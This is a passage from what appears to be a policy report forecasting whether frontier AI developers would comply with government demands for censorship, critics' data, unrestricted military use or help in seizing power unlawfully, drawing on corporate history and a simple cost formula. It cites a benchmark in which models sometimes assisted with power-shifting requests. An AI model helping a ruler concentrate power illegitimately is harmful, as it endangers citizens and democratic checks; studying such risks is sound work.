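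Access to courts does not remove the pressure, however. Nine American law firms settled although they could have gone to court, and Anthropic switched off two models in June without waiting for a ruling. Authoritarian practices also occur in democracies. Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six government and police AI systems in the United States, Britain, the Netherlands, Israel, China and Russia. They found features that enable repression, such as weak oversight and merged databases, in both democracies and autocracies, though they had expected these features to vary greatly between the two. Because they chose systems used for surveillance, policing or control of information, their study shows that such features can occur in democracies but not how often they do.

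A handful of cases can't yield a reliable refusal rate. In the Pentagon dispute, one of the four main developers refused. Even if their decisions had been independent, a standard 95% confidence interval for the underlying refusal rate would run from under 1% to about 81%. They were not independent, because OpenAI made its deal knowing that Anthropic had been shut out. Historians also chose many of the older cases because they were notorious. The cases can still support a judgment about which conditions make refusal more likely, especially where the same condition mattered in several countries.

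The last objection is that AI developers may themselves become a source of unchecked power, so a report on how they can resist governments addresses the wrong danger. Ball and Hackemann say that model makers already hold "extraordinary, and often unchecked, power", and Anthropic told its investors that AI could concentrate wealth and power. The objection is strong, because the trust and founders' shares that would help Anthropic refuse an abusive order would also help it refuse a legitimate one, and no voter chose the trustees. The comparison shows when a developer is likely to refuse, but not whether it is right to do so.

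Ball and Hackemann want many competing models so that no single company decides what people can learn. But if Gregory is right, more competitors also make it easier for a government to find a company that will do what it wants.

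## What the record predicts for four kinds of government demand

A developer deciding whether to refuse a government can compare what it would lose either way. In its simplest form, the firm refuses when

C > q × L × (1 − r)

C is what the firm would lose in customers, staff and reputation by complying, minus anything the government pays it. If the firm refuses, the government punishes it with probability q, the punishment causes a loss of L, and courts or allies recover a share r of that loss.

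Suppose, with invented numbers, that a government is 80% likely to punish a refusal and that the punishment would cost a developer $5 billion. If the developer expects to recover 60% of that loss in court, its expected loss from refusing is 0.8 × $5 billion × 0.4, or $1.6 billion. If it expects to recover nothing, the expected loss is $4 billion. If complying costs $2 billion, the developer refuses in the first case and complies in the second. It breaks even when it expects to recover half the loss (r = 0.5), so a fairly small change in how it expects judges to rule can reverse its decision.

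For American developers, q and r both changed in 2026. According to Fortune (2026), the government had never designated an American company a supply chain risk before Anthropic, so developers had little reason to expect it. Judge Lin then blocked the widest measures, but the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's narrower one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) argues that the ruling conflates open licensing terms with hostile acts. CCIA is a technology trade association and has an interest in a narrow law, but its reading matches the dissenting judge's. A developer that writes limits into a contract should now expect to recover less.

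Among other things, the formula ignores the risk a firm still faces after complying, so q should be the extra risk that refusing adds. The law firms that settled with the Trump administration received subpoenas anyway. If the developer in the example faced a 50% chance of the same punishment even after complying, refusing would add only 30 percentage points of risk. Its expected loss from refusing would then be $1.5 billion even if courts gave it no help, and it would refuse.

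After rivals accept a demand, C falls because unhappy customers and staff have fewer places to go, and q rises because the government can manage without the firm that refuses.

The formula also treats a firm as one person. At IG Farben and Degussa, division heads with friends in the ministries kept expanding against their chairmen's wishes. The head of a developer's government business will probably estimate a smaller C than its researchers do.

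Conviction is the hardest to fit into the rule. One can count it as a very large C, but then the rule can't predict refusals, only explain them afterwards.

### The forecasts

Each range below is this report's own judgment of the chance that more than half of the frontier developers facing a demand comply with most of it within a year. Leaving the country counts as not cooperating. The home government is the U.S. government under an administration that is willing to punish firms selectively, while U.S. courts still work. The host is an authoritarian government in another country where the developers already have users.

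| Demand | Home government | Host government |
|---|---|---|
| Fit model answers to official speech rules | 55–75% | 80–90% |
| Hand over records of government critics | 25–45%, before a judge has upheld the demand | 65–85% with data or staff in the country, 10–25% without |
| Allow military or police use without the firm's restrictions | 85–95% | 10–30% |
| Help a ruler keep power unlawfully | 10–25% if openly unlawful, 40–65% if it looks lawful | 5–15% if openly unlawful, 30–50% if it looks lawful |

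The home column leaves out Chinese developers. They have no independent court to turn to and would almost certainly comply with any of these demands from Beijing.

The ranges are wide because the cases are few and not independent of each other. The ranges are forecasts of what firms would do if asked, not of how often governments will ask.

### Fitting answers to speech rules

Yahoo, Microsoft, Google and LinkedIn all censored their services to operate in China, and Google stopped only by giving up its Chinese search site. An AI developer could comply more easily than those companies did, because it can change a chatbot's answers in one country with a different system prompt. If it refused, it would lose access to the market, and no local court would restore it.

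OpenAI has already described how it would comply. In *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026), OpenAI promises that ChatGPT will tell users in each answer what type of information it removed and why. Localization may change the chatbot's language or tone, but not the substance or balance of the facts. These promises cover OpenAI's own consumer products.

The ChatGPT version that OpenAI has discussed with the Abu Dhabi company G42 is meant for the Emirati government's use, according to *OpenAI in talks with Abu Dhabi’s G42 to create specialized ChatGPT version* (Albergotti, 2026). One person who worked on the project told Albergotti that the country hoped the chatbot would project a political line consistent with the monarchy's. It is unclear whether the promise about balance would apply to that version, but OpenAI's ban on helping with persecution or mass surveillance applies to every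 deployment.

If a host government also banned the notices to users, the range should fall to perhaps 55–75%, because at least OpenAI would have to break a public promise.

In the United States, the pressure is less formal. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission, the consumer protection agency, sought comment on a proposed policy statement about companies that secretly train models to give ideologically distorted answers. Calvert (2026) calls the premise speculative in *Chilling Political Dissent*. Ball and Hackemann add that the administration has pressed companies to remove instructions about diversity from their models. Officials may reasonably object to a biased chatbot, and a developer that corrects a real slant has done nothing wrong.

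American courts protect speech strongly, so a developer would have a good chance of defeating an open order to favor particular views, and the range for such an order would be 20–40%. The table's 55–75% is for private pressure, such as an official's complaint. A court has nothing to strike down in that case, and users can't see the change, so C and r are both close to zero.

The best sign of accommodation would be a sudden change in a model's political answers soon after an official complained about them. Outsiders would need to have tested the earlier version, because models already treat countries differently. Suzor reports in *An Export We Don’t Want* that ten widely used models were more than twice as likely to refuse to criticize repressive governments, such as China's and Turkey's, as permissive ones, such as Chile's and Japan's.

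Suzor belongs to the Oversight Board, which Meta created and funds to advise on content decisions. The Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* leaves open whether developers intended the difference. Censored training text could produce the difference with no government involved, so the result is weak evidence of cooperation with governments.

Another Board member, Asare-Kyei (2026), writes in *Government Influence on AI Chatbots is a Black Box. That Must Change* that the Board filed freedom of information requests in five countries about official influence on chatbots, and that the authorities declined all of them. The home range should fall if developers begin publishing the requests they receive from governments, or if a developer sues over the commission's statement.

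### Handing over user data

Developers comply with ordinary warrants, and most people would want them to. The forecast concerns records of people who have criticized the government.

Chatbot companies hold more of this material than most companies. Besides conversations, a company may keep what it has inferred about a user, and an AI agent connected to someone's email or browser may have access to private messages and passwords (Abdalla 2026). *Government Demands of Artificial Intelligence* summarizes a discussion at the Global Network Initiative, a group of companies, campaigners and academics.

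Police can also use a prompt to identify the person who typed it. In one American case, a ChatGPT user shared prompts in an anonymous chat with an undercover FBI officer, and the government used them to try to identify the user. The case concerned child safety, and Abdalla considers the request properly limited. But the same method could identify everyone who asked a chatbot how to organize a strike.

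Reddit is the closest recent case of a company refusing its own government. In the first half of 2026 it resisted four grand jury subpoenas about users who had criticized federal immigration agents, on the grounds that their speech seemed to be constitutionally protected, according to *Reddit resisted giving users' personal data to the U.S. government* (Whittaker, 2026). Each term in the formula favored refusal, since anonymity matters greatly to Reddit's users and the company had a strong legal argument. Reddit disclosed these refusals itself, so they show that a company can resist but not how often companies do.

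AI developers have similar arguments, but one that needs export permission or is seeking a large federal contract has more reason than Reddit to give in to a subpoena that few people will ever hear about. The home range therefore reaches 45%.

Whether a company gives user data to a host government depends more on where the data is stored than on the company's principles. Yahoo and Telenor had records or staff within reach of the police and handed records over, while Google kept Gmail out of China and never faced the same demand there. The two ranges for host governments would move closer together if developers started storing conversations in data centers like the one in Abu Dhabi. Giving a local partner access to the logs would also raise the risk of disclosure, and deleting them quickly would lower it.

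### Military and police use without restrictions

Of the forecasts for a home government, this one merits the most confidence, because OpenAI, xAI and Google have already accepted the demand and only Anthropic has refused.

Refusing has since become harder. Under draft purchasing rules, a company that sells AI to federal agencies would have to allow any lawful use and could not withdraw that permission, according to *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026). A developer could then no longer sell first and argue about limits later, because insisting on limits would disqualify it from selling to those agencies.

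The government also appears to lose little when a firm refuses. Lockheed Martin, the largest American defense contractor, told Fortune (2026) in March that it expected "minimal impacts" from losing Claude because it did not depend on a single model supplier.

Anthropic has not lost all its government business by refusing, though. The forecasting company FutureSearch gives it only a 5% chance of winning a defense or intelligence contract worth at least $100 million by May 2027, but also notes that a recent agreement with the civilian purchasing agency covers about 500 organizations. For a developer considering refusal, L is therefore large for defense sales and much smaller elsewhere.

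A foreign authoritarian army has less leverage, because it can threaten little beyond a developer's local sales, while the developer's home government can forbid the deal. Masnick (2026) reports that even Anthropic, which had refused the Pentagon four months earlier, complied the same day with the June export order on its two newest models.

But if Washington encouraged a sale to a friendly monarchy, the estimate for hosting should rise to roughly 40–60%. Microsoft's experience with Israeli military intelligence suggests that a developer would then limit one service after bad publicity and keep selling the rest.

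The home range should fall if the full D.C. Circuit reverses the ruling against Anthropic, or if a second large developer refuses a contract term after a threat. OpenAI says its agreement lets it run its own filters. If the Pentagon starts to remove that right from developers' contracts, it wants more than it has so far obtained.

### Helping a ruler keep power unlawfully

A ruler who wants to cancel an election or jail the opposition needs many people to obey. Some may refuse, and such refusals have sometimes protected a country. AI could do part of these people's work, so a developer's decision might matter more here than in the other three cases.

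Firms have rarely received such a request in plain terms. The industrialists who paid for Hitler's 1933 campaign had heard Göring predict that the election would be the last for a long time, but their donations looked like ordinary politics. When Apple and Google removed Navalny's voting app, they were obeying a legal order from Russia's censor. Sania and colleagues cite the Nazi government's use of IBM technology to organize genocide, but the machines IBM sold were for sorting and counting records, which had many innocent uses.

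This is why there are two home ranges. If a court had already ruled the conduct unlawful, most developers would probably refuse, because staff would leave if they complied and executives could face prosecution if the ruler fell, as Telenor's experience with the Norwegian police suggests. A request for a list of "security threats" a month before an election would be much harder to recognize as unlawful. A developer that has accepted "any lawful use" has also largely left it to the government to decide what is lawful.

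A ruler doesn't need most developers to help. If four developers each had a 20% chance of helping and decided independently, the chance that at least three would help would be about 3%, but the chance that at least one would help would be 59% (1 − 0.8⁴). In practice their decisions would be connected, which brings the two figures closer together, but the table still understates the danger for this demand.

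Developers could also train their models to refuse. Under Anthropic's published principles, Claude should not help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. But those principles do not govern the models the company supplies to the Defense Department, according to *Corporations Constitute Intelligence* (2026). A safeguard that applies only to the public version would be missing where an illegitimate government is most likely to ask for such help.

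Even the public versions do not refuse reliably. *PowerBench* (Martorell, Brau and colleagues, 2026) tested 24 models, half American and half Chinese, on requests for help in shifting power. The models refused 23.6% of requests to gain power by taking it from someone else. They refused 13.8% when the loser was one person and 41.3% when it was a whole society. Average refusal rates across all types of request ranged from about 1% for the most compliant model to 35% for the least.

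The requests did not specify a method, so many could have been met lawfully, and models would presumably refuse an openly criminal plan more often. The models also refused 20.3% of control requests that shifted nobody's power. The study is therefore better evidence that models differ widely than that any would help with a coup.

The range should rise if a government excludes a developer's staff from the systems that run its models, orders a version with fewer refusals, or ignores a court ruling while continuing to use the model. Senior researchers resigning without explanation would also be a weak warning sign.

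### What other forecasters expect

Published forecasts mostly concern what governments will do, so they bear on how often developers will face these demands. Forecasting Research's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a poll of experts from May and June 2026. If AI progress is rapid, the median expert sees about a 25% chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies become authoritarian by 2040. Without assuming rapid progress, the panel expects the number of authoritarian states among the ten largest economies to stay about the same. The eight democracies include the United States, Britain and France, where several leading developers are based.

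The panel also gave a 50% chance that the United States, Britain or the European Union would block a model's initial release on safety grounds by 2030. Two days after the survey closed, the US government restricted Anthropic's two newest models. The restriction did not meet the question's terms because Anthropic had already released the models, but it suggests that a question limited to initial releases leaves out much of what governments can do.

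One prediction market dealt more directly with the developers themselves. In early March 2026, traders on Manifold's play-money market *Outcomes of the Anthropic vs. US government feud?* gave an 87% chance that OpenAI would sign a substantially weaker contract than Anthropic had wanted. They gave a 76% chance to a court injunction against the designation, which Judge Lin granted later that month. OpenAI had already announced its deal, so the 87% mostly reflected how traders judged the contract's wording. It is still consistent with the forecast here that rivals usually accept what one firm has refused.

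Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports a survey of 362 foreign policy experts, most of them in North America. Nearly 70% thought frontier labs would gain more political leverage from AI than any other nonstate group. *The Closing Window* (2026) also predicts that AI companies will grow more powerful and use their influence to lobby against limits on AI development.

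If both are right, developers will be better able to refuse a government, but they may not want to, because a company lobbying officials for light regulation has a reason not to offend them over surveillance. The survey's respondents were almost evenly split between expecting two or three actors to be able to build frontier models by 2035 and expecting dozens. The number of capable suppliers may matter more for these forecasts than political influence, since dozens of them would raise nearly every range in the table.

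As Martorell and colleagues note, work on how people might use AI to seize power is still largely theoretical. None of these forecasts gives the odds that a developer would help, so the ranges for that demand are the least certain in the table.

### Safeguards that would change the odds

Keeping both the data and the model outside a country is the most effective protection against its government. It accounts for the gap between 65–85% and 10–25% in the table, and it works regardless of who runs the company. The developer loses some speed, and may lose the market if the government insists on local storage.

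Binding contract terms help less than they seemed to a year ago. Anthropic's written limits gave it a clear position to defend, but the D.C. Circuit let the Pentagon treat them as a risk, and the planned purchasing rules could forbid them. Terms that limit what the developer itself can do may last longer. If a developer deletes its business customers' conversations after 30 days, as it promised them, it has no older records to hand over when a government demands them.

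Outside audits would raise C, because a firm that expects exposure loses more by complying quietly. Polaroid's ban on sales to the South African government failed partly because nobody checked its distributor, and Anthropic could not see how the military used Claude. For speech, auditors would need a log of official requests and access to a model's current and past versions. Such audits might lower the home forecast for speech by 15 to 20 points. They would do little about military use, because developers have accepted it openly.

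The law firms' failure to hold out together suggests that companies have to make a joint commitment before the government makes its demand. AI developers have already taken different positions on military use, so a joint pledge on that is probably too late. No leading developer is known to have agreed to help a ruler stay in power illegally, so each would give up very little today by pledging not to. The pledge should name specific acts, such as helping to identify protesters for arrest or to overturn a certified election, because a government will describe whatever it demands as lawful. Each developer would also have to apply the pledge to its military models.

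Court protection matters most when it is quick. Judge Lin blocked the measures against Anthropic in less than a month, before most of the predicted loss occurred. A ruling two years later might have recovered very little of it. In the worked example, lowering r from 0.6 to 0.4 raises the expected loss from refusing from $1.6 billion to $2.4 billion, enough to make the developer comply. If the full D.C. Circuit reversed the ruling against Anthropic, the home range for military use might fall only to 75–90%, because OpenAI, xAI and Google wanted the work anyway.
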